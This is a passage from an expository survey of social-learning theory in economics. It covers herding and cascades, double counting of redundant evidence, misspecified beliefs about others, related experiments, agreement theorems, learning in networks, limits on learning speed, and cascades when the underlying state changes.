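The 25 farmers are right 70% of the time, as they would be if they all copied the first, so they lose only the cost of the extra tests. If a test costs 0.05, the 24 extra tests cost 1.2 in total. Each later farmer gains about 0.28, so the total gain exceeds that cost after five of them. Requiring tests without hiding earlier choices would achieve much less, because farmers in a cascade would test and then still follow the crowd.

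Ivanik and Lukyanov study another policy, which rewards people for making less popular choices. While nobody investigates, everyone makes the same choice, so that choice becomes more popular and the reward for the alternative grows. Eventually a farmer is nearly indifferent between the two, so gathering evidence is worth the effort again even though the public belief hasn't changed.

For an indifferent farmer, the value of a weak normal signal is proportional to the square root of its precision, so a signal with a hundredth of the precision has a tenth of the value. Learning can therefore continue even if each unit of precision takes a fixed amount of effort, a condition that would stop learning in Burguet and Vives's model. But the reward for making a choice that nobody else is making must be at least as large as the prize for being right. Brandl and colleagues found that subsidies for dissent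 must be close to that size when signals are free.

Such rewards can also lead people to choose what they know is wrong. If the reward is twice the prize, about a quarter of farmers choose wrongly even after the group has learned the truth. If popularity depends mainly on the latest choice, farmers may switch back and forth forever without anyone investigating.

Vives shows that better initial public information can leave later agents worse off, because it discourages earlier ones from gathering their own. Suppose each unit of precision costs 1 and the noise in the public average has a precision of 2. If public precision starts at 0.2, the first generation gathers enough evidence to raise it to 1.48. If it starts at 0.5, they gather less, and public precision rises only to 1. In both cases, later generations gather no evidence.

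*Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2026) proves that more informative private signals can leave some later agents worse off, because they change how much earlier choices reveal. Making private evidence easier to obtain may be a safer policy. In a model where learning privately and learning from others both take effort, *Too Costly To Follow Blindly* (Ghosh, 2021) finds that only reducing the effort of private learning is sure to raise welfare.

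## Wrong models of other people: double counting and other mistakes

Nearly all the results so far assume that farmers understand how other farmers decide. In these models, each farmer knows how good the others' evidence is, what the others want and how much of the past the others have seen, and so can work out what each new choice adds. Real people can get any of this wrong. One common mistake, called redundancy neglect, is to treat other people's choices or reports as independent evidence when they partly repeat the same earlier evidence.

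### Counting the same signal again and again

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study this mistake in a setting where rational agents would be certain to learn. Private beliefs are unbounded, and all agents state their exact beliefs. But each agent assumes that every earlier report reflects only the reporter's own signal.

The second agent makes no error, because the first report does contain only one signal. The third agent adds up the first two reports and so counts the first signal twice, since the second report already includes it. The fourth adds up three reports, which contain the first signal once, once and twice, and so counts it four times. The count doubles with each later report. From the second report on, the first signal has as much weight as all the other signals combined.

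Suppose the seed is good, but the first two farmers get soil-test readings of −1 and every later farmer gets +1. Each reading shifts the odds by a factor of about 7.4.

| Farmer | Reading | Odds with correct counting | Odds with double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 7.4 to 1 against | 7.4 to 1 against |
| 2 | −1 | 55 to 1 against | 55 to 1 against |
| 3 | +1 | 7.4 to 1 against | 55 to 1 against |
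| 4 | +1 | Even | 3,000 to 1 against |
| 5 | +1 | 7.4 to 1 in favour | 9 million to 1 against |
| 6 | +1 | 55 to 1 in favour | 80 trillion to 1 against |

Strong signals don't solve the problem. The fifth farmer would need a reading above 9 to favour the seed, the sixth a reading above 17 and the seventh a reading above 33, although readings for good seed average 1. The chance of such a reading shrinks so fast that, with positive probability, nobody ever gets one.

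Eyster and Rabin simulated double counting with the signals from the earlier unbounded example, and about 11% of groups became certain of the wrong state. By the tenth report, 99.7% of beliefs were probabilities above 95% or below 5%. Rational herds are almost never both confident and wrong, because they are well calibrated.

Double counters always become certain of one state or the other. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, repaired a gap in the original proof of this. The logarithm of the public odds, divided by a factor that doubles with each report, approaches a limit that depends mostly on the first few signals. Because the first signal varies continuously and is independent of the rest, the probability that this limit is exactly zero is zero. The doubling factor grows without bound, so the log odds go to plus or minus infinity.

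Watching others can therefore make people worse off on average, which never happens to rational agents. If the loss is the fourth power of the distance between the stated probability and the truth, someone who always says 50% loses 1/16, while the double counters in the simulation lose about 1/9 in the long run. Eyster and Rabin also consider three people who take turns forever and get a new signal each time. They may become certain of something false, even though each could learn the truth alone.

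Whether agents learn depends on how fast the extra weight grows. Bohren (2014), in *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification*, compares this result with a 2013 model by Guarino and Jehiel in which the extra weight on early signals grows only in proportion to time. Each early signal's share of the total weight then shrinks to zero, and agents who state exact beliefs still learn.

### Misjudging how many people think for themselves

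Bohren's own model allows for milder errors. Some agents, the watchers, see all earlier choices, while the rest see none and follow their own signals. The watchers know that both kinds exist but may be wrong about the share of each.

Suppose 80% of farmers are watchers and signals have accuracy 0.7. If all the watchers adopt the seed, 94% of farmers adopt it when it is good and 86% when it is bad. Watchers who know the true shares can eventually tell from the number of rejections whether the herd is right. The table shows what happens if they have the shares wrong.

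| Believed share of watchers | Adoption expected if the seed is good | Adoption expected if it is bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 72% | The 86% who adopt a bad seed make it look good, so a wrong herd can last |
| 80% | 94% | 86% | Watchers learn the truth |
| 95% | 98.5% | 96.5% | The 94% who adopt a good seed make it look bad, so even a correct herd breaks up |

Bohren proves that there are three ranges like these whenever enough farmers are watchers. If watchers underestimate their own share by enough, they always become certain, sometimes of the truth and sometimes of a falsehood. If they overestimate it by enough, their beliefs never settle. In between, they learn the truth, and this middle range always includes some room for error on both sides of the true share. With signals of accuracy 0.7, Bohren's formulas give these ranges:

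| True share of watchers | Watchers learn if they believe the share is between |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0% and 50% |
| 50% | 28% and 69% |
| 80% | 71% and 87% |
| 90% | 85% and 94% |

The larger the share of people who watch others, the more accurately people need to know that share. If it is below about 29%, underestimating it cannot make an error permanent, because even someone who believed every choice was independent would see more right choices than wrong ones.

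The direction of the error also affects when a government should publish evidence. If people underestimate how much others copy, Bohren concludes, public information works best when it comes early, because later corrections have to overcome stronger beliefs. If people overestimate it, the government has to keep publishing information, because a correct herd will otherwise break up.

### When a tiny error is enough

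*Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2017) extends the positive part of this result to many other mistakes, including cases where different people make different mistakes. In its two-state model, people still learn the truth if their assumptions are close enough to correct. But Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) found that arbitrarily small errors about other people's preferences can lead a group to a false conclusion.

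Bohren and Hauser attribute the difference largely to their assumption of uniformly informative actions. This assumption requires that, whatever people currently believe, each state has some action that is more common in that state than in the other. Bohren's model meets this condition because some people always follow their own signals. If everyone watches everyone else, the condition fails, because a confident crowd acts almost the same way in both states.

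For example, suppose all farmers see the full history and have the same unbounded signals as before. One farmer in a hundred dislikes the new seed and always rejects it, but the others think that two in a hundred do. Now suppose the seed is bad, but a run of adoptions has made the farmers confident that it is good. As their confidence grows, the share of rejections falls towards 1%. They expect at least 2% whether the seed is good or bad, and slightly more if it is bad. They therefore take the low share of rejections as evidence that the seed is good, and the wrong herd can last forever.

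In this example, the mistake begins to reinforce the herd once the public odds exceed about 110 to 1. If the farmers think the share of habitual rejecters is 1.1% instead of 2%, this happens at about 1,000 to 1. A smaller error only delays the problem, because the information in each choice keeps shrinking while the error stays the same size.

Now suppose that 10% of farmers see nobody else's choice. Rejections are then about five percentage points more common when the seed is bad, however confident the other farmers are, and an error of one point is too small to cancel that difference. Frick and colleagues' results concern settings that lack this protection, or that have infinitely many states and private actions. With infinitely many states, a false state can be so close to the truth that a small error makes it fit better.

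The two results are therefore compatible. The example suggests that in a real group, small mistakes about others become dangerous mainly when confidence is already very high and almost nobody still judges independently.

### Why it can help to underrate others

Some errors speed up learning. Arieli and colleagues study agents who see all earlier choices and understand their own signals, but misjudge how often others have strong evidence. They call agents condescending if the agents underestimate how often this happens.

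The tail exponent measures how quickly strong evidence becomes rare. In the earlier unbounded example it is 1, and rational farmers learn inefficiently. The table shows what happens after n identical choices if the farmers believe the exponent has a different value. It gives rates of growth or decline, without constant factors.

| Believed exponent | Public odds | Chance of leaving a wrong crowd | Chance of leaving a right crowd | Result |
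|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | n² | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | Wrong herds can last forever |
| 1 (correct) | n | 1/n | 1/n² | Farmers learn, but inefficiently |
| 3/2 | n^(2/3) | 1/n^(2/3) | 1/n^(4/3) | Farmers learn efficiently |
| 2 | √n | 1/√n | 1/n | No herd ever lasts |

As before, learning requires that the chances of leaving a wrong crowd add up to infinity and that the chances of leaving a right crowd have a finite sum. Both conditions hold if the believed exponent is 3/2. Wrong runs also end quickly enough that the expected number of mistakes is finite.

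Arieli and colleagues prove that learning is efficient if the believed exponent exceeds the true one by less than 1, and fails altogether if it is lower or exceeds the true one by 1 or more. This holds for every true exponent, including those for which Brandl and colleagues showed that a planner can't make rational agents learn efficiently by controlling what they see. Condescending farmers rely too much on their own signals, so each is wrong more often than necessary given the history, but later farmers learn more from their choices.

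Underrating others helps only if everyone does so to a similar, moderate degree. Overrating others by any amount is unsafe in this model, because wrong herds can last if people believe the exponent is even slightly lower than it is.

### When people share their interpretations

People also tell one another what the evidence means. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models people who keep receiving private signals and share both their beliefs about which hypothesis is true and their views of what evidence each hypothesis predicts. They may listen to different people about each. Over time, everyone adopts a common interpretation, shaped mostly by the most influential interpreters. Everyone then becomes certain of whichever hypothesis best fits the group's combined data under that interpretation.

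In one example, two communities are trying to decide whether a vaccine works. In both, 70% of people are vaccinated, but the communities see different data and have different expectations.

| Share of severe cases among unvaccinated people | Community 1 | Community 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actually observed | 30% | 70% |
| Expected if the vaccine works | 70% | 95% |
| Expected if it doesn't | 30% | 20% |

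Community 2 has five eighths of the influence over beliefs. If the communities share only their beliefs, both conclude that the vaccine works, as Community 2 would have done alone. If they also share their expectations, and Community 2 has nine tenths of the influence over those, both conclude that it doesn't. Community 2's influence leads Community 1 to adopt a standard under which an effective vaccine must be almost perfect. By that standard, Community 1's own data count about four times as strongly against the vaccine as before, while Community 2's data still count about as much in favour.

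In this example, no single hypothesis is true for everyone, since the vaccine protects people in one community but not in the other. When one hypothesis is true for everyone, the effect of sharing interpretations depends on who misreads the evidence. If everyone starts with a correct view of what the truth predicts for their own data, sharing interpretations can't improve on sharing beliefs alone, and it can do harm when people see different kinds of data. If some people misread their data, sharing interpretations can spread either the correct reading or the mistaken one, depending on whose reading has more influence.

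The model assumes that people never revise their interpretations in response to the data, so mistakes are more persistent than they would be among people who notice when their predictions fail.

### Which mistakes people make in experiments

Most laboratory experiments on social learning follow the basic model and pay participants for choosing correctly. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined the data from 13 such experiments and found that people rely too much on their own signals. On average they went against their signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified doing so. In an earlier version of the study, Weizsäcker calculated that participants who should have followed others earned 53% of what they could have, hardly more than random choice would have earned them.

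Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsäcker's study, confirmed the bias but found it smaller. Weizsäcker had used the sample to estimate how reliable the signals were, although participants had been told the true figures. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. The threshold for going against one's own signal fell to odds of about 1.6 to 1. When participants should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and they earned 87% of what was possible.

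People can give others' choices too little weight and also neglect redundancy, although the two mistakes seem opposite. Someone who underweights those choices overall may still fail to notice that most of them repeat the first. Standard experiments can't easily detect redundancy neglect, because copying a unanimous crowd is usually right whether or not a participant has allowed for the repetition.

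Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, designed a task that separates the two. Each of 168 students saw the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 private coin flips. They then estimated the sum of their own number and all the earlier participants' numbers, and earned more the closer their estimate was.

In half of the sessions, participants moved one at a time and saw all earlier estimates. The rational rule is then to add one's own number to the latest estimate, and participants did this about 75% of the time. But from the fourth turn on, only 17% of estimates were exactly right, because one person's error carried over into later estimates. Of the wrong estimates, 72% erred in the direction that double counting would produce. Participants still earned £18.25 on average, more than the £16.99 they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

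In the other sessions, four people moved at once in each round. Each second-round estimate should include all four first-round numbers, so adding up the second-round estimates counts those numbers four times. A third-round participant should therefore subtract three times the first-round total. Participants made the necessary subtractions in only 16% of the cases that required them. In most games the final estimates were at least ten times as far from zero as they should have been, and participants would have earned substantially more by ignoring the others.

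Double counting therefore did little damage when the latest report summed up everything before it, but it did a lot when people had to correct for overlap themselves. Because the task involved adding whole numbers, it shows that people struggle with the logic of overlapping evidence, but not how often they make this mistake when judging restaurants or medicines.

*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) tested whether the mistake affects how well a group learns. The experiment placed 1,040 online participants in sequences of 40, with 130 sequences in each of two conditions. Participants saw each earlier guess with probability 25% in sparse networks and 75% in dense ones. A participant who used only their private signal would be right 69% of the time.

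| Accuracy of the last eight participants | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 78% | 73% |
| Predicted if everyone double counts | about 88% | 78% |
| Predicted if everyone is rational | not calculated | at least 97% |

Seeing others' guesses improved accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks but only 4.1 points in dense ones. Double counting predicts this pattern, because in a dense network more of the guesses people see reflect the same few early ones. Rational participants would have been so accurate in dense networks that they could hardly have done better in sparse ones.

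Dasaratha and He then removed the overlap in a second experiment with 624 people. The first 32 participants in each sequence saw no one else's guesses, and the later ones saw only guesses from those 32. Accuracy now improved when people saw more guesses, from 68.2% for participants who saw a quarter of them to 72.5% for those who saw three quarters. This is good evidence that overlap, rather than the number of guesses, caused the problem in the first experiment.

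The main experiment also shows both mistakes. Participants went against their own signals only 37% as often as pure double counters would have, which agrees with Weizsäcker's finding. This stubbornness gave later participants some independent evidence, as condescension does, but not enough to offset the double counting in dense networks.

Long runs of identical choices also persuade people more than they should. Bohren describes a 2008 experiment by Koessler and colleagues in which one participant, the expert, had a more accurate signal than the rest and should always have followed it. Experts with contrary signals broke 65% of runs of two identical choices, but only 15% of runs of five or more. As a run grew, participants' stated beliefs strengthened roughly as if each choice had revealed a new signal. The overturning principle requires well-informed people to dissent, but the experts did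 so less often as runs grew longer.

People may double count less when they can find out where information came from. *Treasure Hunt*, a field experiment on learning through conversation, compared a model in which people double count signals that reach them by several routes with one in which they keep track of each signal's source. The second model fitted better once the analysis allowed for signals travelling at most two steps and becoming garbled on the way. People in conversation can say who told them something, but the participants in Dasaratha and He's experiment saw only guesses and could not trace the evidence behind them.

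## Repeated exchange: why agreement is not the same as truth

In nearly all the models so far, each farmer decides once and never reacts to anyone who comes later. But people in a village, a committee or a profession watch one another for years and keep revising their decisions. Rational people who do this usually end up agreeing, but their shared conclusion can be much less accurate than their combined evidence would allow.

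### Why rational people end up agreeing

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge is a strong requirement because both people must know the fact, each must know that the other knows it, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

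The proof is an averaging argument. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for an event is a and Ben's is b, and let C be everything that is common knowledge between them. Any private evidence Ann might have within C must lead her to a, or else a would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given C is an average over all the evidence she might have, so it is also a. The same reasoning for Ben shows that it is b, so a and b are equal.

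*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their probabilities and revising them. If each has finitely many possible pieces of evidence, they agree after finitely many turns.

For example, someone draws one of nine balls numbered 1 to 9 and asks Ann and Ben whether its number is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or equal to 9. The number drawn is 1.

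| Turn | Speaker | Stated probability | Numbers a listener can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1/3 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Ben | 1/2 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Ben | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |

On the third turn Ann repeats her answer of 1/3, which still gives Ben new information. If the number had been 4, his answer would have made her certain, so he can now rule it out. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that for any number n, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only on the nth.

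### Two coins

Ann and Ben agreed on the answer they would have reached by pooling their evidence, but this doesn't always happen. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Ann and Ben each see a different one, and the question is whether the coins match. Ann thinks the probability of a match is one half whether her coin shows heads or tails, and so does Ben. Each says "one half", which reveals nothing about either coin, so they go on saying it forever. They agree from the start and their agreement is common knowledge, yet they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw.

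The example works for a group of any size. In *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013) describe a version in which each person sees a random 0 or 1 and the question is whether the sum is odd. Everyone can agree that the probability of an odd sum is one half and still know no more about the answer than one person would alone.

In both versions the pieces of evidence are conclusive together but useless on their own. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, study the opposite case, in which each further piece of evidence is less valuable to someone who already has others. They prove that if two experts with such evidence nearly agree, their estimates are also close to the one they would make if they shared all their evidence.

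The standard assumption in this literature, that signals are independent given the state, also rules out the coin problem. Mossel and colleagues prove that under this assumption, if everyone's exact probability is common knowledge, the agreed probability is the one that all the signals together would justify, however the group came to agree.

A farmer's probability already reflects her own signal, so once she knows the agreed probability, her signal can't help her predict what the pooled evidence would show. If it could, she would have revised her probability. The same is true of every other farmer, so given the agreed probability, the pooled probability is uncorrelated with each signal's strength, and therefore with their total strength. But the pooled probability rises whenever the total rises, so the two can be uncorrelated only if the agreed probability already determines the total.

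### Agreeing on what to do

People often see only one another's choices. Suppose two farmers each take one reading from the soil test that averages +1 for good seed and −1 for bad. Every season they see each other's last choice and decide again whether to adopt the seed, but they never find out how well they did. One farmer's reading is 1.5, which favours good seed by 20 to 1, and the other's is −1.2, which favours bad seed by 11 to 1.

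1. In the first season, one adopts and the other rejects. Each choice shows only whether the reading was positive or negative, which is worth about 5.3 to 1.
2. In the second season, both farmers have evidence stronger than 5.3 to 1, so neither changes. Each now knows that the other's evidence is at least that strong, and evidence of that kind is worth about 17 to 1 on average.
3. In the third season, the farmer with odds of 20 to 1 still adopts. The farmer with 11 to 1 gives way.

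From then on both adopt, as they would have if they had compared readings. By holding out, they found out whose evidence was stronger, though neither ever learns the other's exact reading and their confidence still differs. In *Strategic Observational Learning*, Migrow (2023) proves that two people in a model of this kind end up acting as they would if they shared all their evidence, provided the model treats the two sides of the question symmetrically. In asymmetric settings, they may agree while there is still something to learn.

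In larger groups, people can agree on an action that reflects only a small fraction of the group's evidence. Mossel and colleagues give the example of a Senate of 100 people in a much larger population, where everyone has a signal that is right two times in three. The senators share their signals and settle on an action, which everyone else then learns. The odds that the Senate's choice is right are about 5,000 to 1, while the odds for a citizen's own signal are only 2 to 1, so all the citizens follow the Senate. Everyone then knows that everyone agrees. But there is about one chance in 5,000 that most senators have wrong signals, and that chance doesn't shrink as the number of citizens grows.

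Unbounded private beliefs solve this problem. Some citizens would then have evidence stronger than 5,000 to 1 and would refuse to follow the Senate, so its choice could not become the agreed one without further exchange. Mossel and colleagues prove that when private beliefs are unbounded and the best actions are common knowledge, the probability that the agreed action is correct tends to one as the group grows.

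### Leaving out the timing

This result doesn't depend on who acted when. *Social Learning Equilibria* (Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues, 2018) turns that into a general method. Real people may decide in groups, talk to whoever is next to them in the queue, or change their minds a few days later, and a theorist rarely knows the details. The paper therefore analyzes only the long-run outcome. In a social learning equilibrium, each agent has a private signal and some information about other people's signals, and takes the best action given both. The long-run outcome of any process of observation among rational agents is such an equilibrium, so whatever holds for all these equilibria holds for the long-run outcome of every such process.

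Mossel and colleagues apply this to an infinite group with two states, two actions and independent signals. If everyone knows everyone else's final action, they all take the same action, and it is correct when private beliefs are unbounded. If private beliefs are bounded, the shared action is correct at least as often as that of an expert who always gets the strongest possible signal. This is Lobel and Sadler's standard of information diffusion.

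In a very large group, a typical member's signal has almost no influence on which action the group agrees on, so the agreed action is nearly independent evidence for that member. Some members receive the strongest possible signal against that action and still choose it, so the agreed action must be evidence at least as strong as that signal. The Senate easily meets this condition, since it is right far more often than two times in three. The result guarantees a minimum accuracy, which is low when signals are weak.

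### Networks in which agreement brings the truth

When private beliefs are bounded, whether a large group learns depends on the network. *Bayesian learning in social networks* (Gale and Kariv, 2003) introduced the model that later authors use. Each agent gets one private signal, then chooses an action at every date, having seen its neighbours' earlier choices. In a connected network, everyone eventually takes the same action, though their beliefs may differ.

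Mossel and colleagues proved that if observation is always mutual and private beliefs vary continuously, which rules out ties, this common action is almost certain to be correct in a large group. This holds however weak the signals are, provided they carry some information. But when people act only once, in sequence, weak signals produce wrong herds no matter how many people there are.

*Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, by Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), explains why with the example of an infinite grid on which each farmer sees four neighbours.

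1. All the farmers eventually settle on the same action. Every position on the grid is alike, so there is some date T by which any given farmer has almost certainly settled.
2. Take two farmers more than 2T steps apart. By date T, no information has had time to reach both of them from the same source, so their choices are independent given the state.
3. Their choices are nevertheless almost certain to be the same. Two independent choices can coincide this reliably only if each is almost fully determined by the state.
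4. The farmers are right more often than not, since their signals are informative. A choice that the state determines, and that is right more than half the time, must be right in both states.

The argument works only if distant parts of the network reach their conclusions separately. For agents who plan ahead, Mossel and colleagues ensure this by requiring the network to be what they call egalitarian. In an egalitarian network, no agent observes more than a fixed number d of others, and whenever one agent observes another, information can get back from the observer to the observed agent in at most L steps.

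A royal family violates the second part. Suppose five royals watch one another, all the commoners watch the royals and their own next-door neighbours, and one royal watches one commoner. If each signal is correct with probability 0.7, there is a 0.24% chance that all five royals start out wrong. In that case, their unanimous choice gives odds of 69 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. A commoner's own signal and those of two neighbours together give odds of at most 13 to 1 against it, so every commoner copies the royals from the second round on. The royal who watches a commoner then has no reason to change either. The group stays wrong forever, whatever its size, even though a chain of observation links every person to every other.

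The first part of the condition matters because people who think ahead may hide what they know. In another example, a king watches all the people, who see only him. He also learns from a small court and, through a regent, from a larger bureaucracy. The people all begin with the same action whatever their signals, so their evidence is lost. They do this because the king would otherwise choose one fixed action forever, and they would learn nothing from him. If the people cared only about the present, they would follow their own signals and, in a large population, everyone including the king would almost certainly learn the truth. Mossel and colleagues doubt that the king would carry out his threat, so the example may depend on a threat that the people should not believe.

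### New evidence every season

So far each person has had a single signal. If farmers instead get a new signal every season, even a farmer with no neighbours eventually learns the truth, so the remaining question is how much faster a group learns.

In the long run, the chance of error after t seasons shrinks roughly like e^(−rt), where r is the speed of learning. If n farmers share their signals, each season brings n times as much evidence, and they learn n times as fast as one farmer alone. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, prove that when farmers see one another's choices but not one another's signals, the speed has a ceiling that doesn't depend on n. For normally distributed signals, such as the soil test, the ceiling is four times the speed of one farmer. A thousand farmers who only watch one another's choices therefore learn no faster in the long run than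 four who share their signals.

The ceiling comes from what it takes to break a wrong consensus. Suppose the seed is good but everyone has rejected it every season.

1. A farmer adopts only when the evidence from their own readings outweighs the evidence in everyone else's rejections.
2. With the soil test, a farmer's own readings add 2 per season on average to the log odds in favour of the truth.
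3. If the rejections added more than 2 per season on the other side, private evidence would fall further and further behind, and the wrong consensus could last forever. That is impossible, because rational farmers with endless readings of their own always learn in the end.
4. The log odds behind a consensus can therefore grow by at most about 2 per season. Because rational beliefs are well calibrated, the chance that the consensus is wrong can't shrink faster than e^(−2t).

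Adding farmers doesn't help, because unanimity is more convincing in a larger group. Each farmer needs stronger evidence to dissent, so their continued agreement reveals less. Harel and colleagues show that when a wrong consensus lasts a long time, every farmer's own readings typically point to the right answer by the end. Each farmer overrides those readings because nobody else has dissented, and the others are doing the same.

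Harel and colleagues consider larger and larger groups, with each person's readings becoming less precise as the group grows so that the group's total evidence per season stays the same. For any given number of seasons after the first, everyone in a large enough group will almost certainly follow the first season's majority. That majority is right about 79% of the time, whereas farmers who pooled their readings would be right 99.9% of the time after ten seasons.

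Harel and colleagues assume that everyone sees everyone and cares only about the current season. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, drop both assumptions for bounded signals. The speed of learning is at most twice the logarithm of the strongest signal's likelihood ratio in any network with a path of observation between every two people, however patient they are. Everyone in such a network learns at the same speed, since anyone could copy a neighbour.

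Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, lowers the ceiling and shows that rationality isn't the cause. Even if a planner could dictate how everyone responds to what they see, somebody in the group would learn no faster than the average log-likelihood ratio of one signal. For signals that are right with probability p, this is

(2p − 1) × log(p/(1 − p))

The table compares the two ceilings with the speed of one farmer alone.

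| Signal accuracy | One farmer alone | Brandl's ceiling | Huang and colleagues' ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.087 | 0.339 (3.9 times as fast) | 1.69 (19 times) |
| 75% | 0.144 | 0.549 (3.8 times) | 2.20 (15 times) |
| 90% | 0.511 | 1.76 (3.4 times) | 4.39 (8.6 times) |

In all three cases, four farmers who share their signals learn faster than the slowest member of any group whose members see only choices.

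Farmers must almost always go along with a confident crowd to make few mistakes, but they must sometimes go against it to inform others. The ceiling on learning speed applies only to the slowest learner, so the planner can sacrifice some farmers to help the rest learn faster. For example, the planner could have half the farmers follow only their latest signal. With signals of accuracy 0.7, those farmers would be wrong 30% of the time forever, but the others would learn faster the larger the group was.

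If the group is large enough and signals are independent, the planner can bring everyone close to the ceiling. When all farmers see one another, the planner can do this by having each farmer follow their own evidence if it is about as strong as they should expect by that date, and otherwise copy last season's majority. Rational farmers wouldn't keep to this rule, because each could do better by always copying the majority. It is unknown how close rational farmers come to the ceiling without a planner.

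Brandl notes that the limit on learning speed would disappear if people had two equally good ways of doing the right thing, because they could use the choice between them as a code. For example, farmers who could plant good seed in either of two equally productive patterns could use the pattern to reveal each new signal without reducing their harvest, and would learn as fast as if they shared all their signals. Learning is slower in these models because people have to communicate through choices that also have to be correct.

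### An experiment with repeated guesses

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated learning with 606 participants. Each game used an urn with six balls of one colour and four of the other, and participants guessed the majority colour in each of 20 rounds. After every guess, each participant saw a new ball drawn from the urn, which had a 60% chance of being the majority colour. Most participants played in groups of eight, and the groups differed in what else their members saw.

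Participants who saw the others' guesses but not their draws did better than those who saw only their own draws, by about 5 percentage points in the early rounds and nearly 10 in the later ones. Participants who saw everyone's draws did better still.

Groups of four and groups of eight did equally well when they saw only guesses. When they saw both draws and guesses, the groups of eight were right about 10 percentage points more often. This fits the idea of a ceiling only loosely, because the theorems concern the very long run. In a simulation of rational players who see only guesses, groups of eight were right 90% of the time in the last round and groups of four 86%, so theory predicts a small advantage for the larger groups over 20 rounds.

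In groups that saw all the draws, participants who also saw others' guesses were right about 5 percentage points more often than those who didn't, and agreed with one another more. This was the most surprising result, because the guesses added no evidence and people who double count might be expected to do worse when they see them. Participants who saw guesses relied on others mainly when the two colours had come up about equally often. In those cases they chose the colour drawn more often 79% of the time, compared with 73% for participants who saw only draws.

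Agranov and colleagues suggest that participants benefited from other people's counting. Many made mistakes in adding up the draws, and some corrected them after seeing what others had concluded. Rational agents never need such help, so the standard models leave this benefit out. It may require a group larger than two, since an earlier experiment with pairs found no significant difference between people who saw each other's guesses and people who didn't.

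## When the truth itself changes

In the models so far, the state stays fixed while people learn about it. But a seed that does well now may fail in a few years, once pests adapt to it, so nobody can be permanently certain of its quality. If that quality has a 5% chance of reversing each season, even a farmer who knew last season's quality for certain would be wrong about this season's 5% of the time. We can still study how closely a group tracks the state, and 95% accuracy is a natural benchmark in this case.

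Learning rules that suit a fixed state can work very badly when the state changes. Suppose farmers publish one soil-test reading each season, and each reading adds 2 on average to the log odds in favour of the truth. The seed is good for 200 seasons and then turns bad. Farmers who assume that quality never changes will need about 200 more seasons to notice. Farmers who allow for a 5% chance of change each season never start one more than 95% sure, so two typical readings are enough to change their minds. *Adaptive Social Learning* (2020) reports a similar delay in a simulated forecasting network, which correctly settled on "sunny" in the first 200 steps but reacted far more slowly once the weather changed.

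### Cascades that run out

Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, add a changing state to the basic model. After each farmer's choice, the state reverses with a fixed probability that everyone knows, and each farmer wants to match the current state. During a cascade, the public belief no longer stands still, because the old evidence is going out of date. If the chance of a reversal is 5% and the public belief is q, then

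new belief = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.9q + 0.05

This moves the belief a tenth of the way back to one half each season. Suppose each signal is correct with probability 0.7 and the first two farmers both get "good" signals.

| Farmer | Public belief that the seed is good | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Follows the signal and adopts |
| 2 | 68% | Follows the signal and adopts |
| 3 | 80% | Adopts regardless of signal |
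| 4 | 77% | Adopts regardless of signal |
| 5 | 74% | Adopts regardless of signal |
| 6 | 72% | Adopts regardless of signal |
| 7 | 69.6% | Follows the signal |

The cascade ends after four farmers, because the public belief has fallen below 70% and a "bad" signal can outweigh it again. If the seventh farmer gets a "good" signal, the belief rises to 81% and a new cascade begins. If the signal is "bad", the farmer rejects the seed and the belief falls to about 50%.

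Moscarini and colleagues prove that every cascade in this model ends, even without outside news. When signals are 70% accurate, a cascade can last for at most 5 farmers if the chance of change is 5%, and at most 26 if it is 1%. Farmers still track the truth poorly. At a 5% chance of change, those outside a cascade are right 70% of the time and those inside one at most 81% of the time, well short of the 95% benchmark.

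If the state changes fast enough, cascades never start. Two "good" signals can raise the public belief to at most 84.5% before farmers allow for a possible change. If the chance of change is 21%, allowing for it lowers the belief back to 70%, and the next farmer still uses their signal. For signals of accuracy a, the threshold for the chance of change is a(1 − a), which is never more than one quarter. When the chance of change is very high, above 79% in this example, the seed's quality reverses almost every season. Cascades then return in another form, with farmers alternating between adopting and rejecting regardless of their signals.

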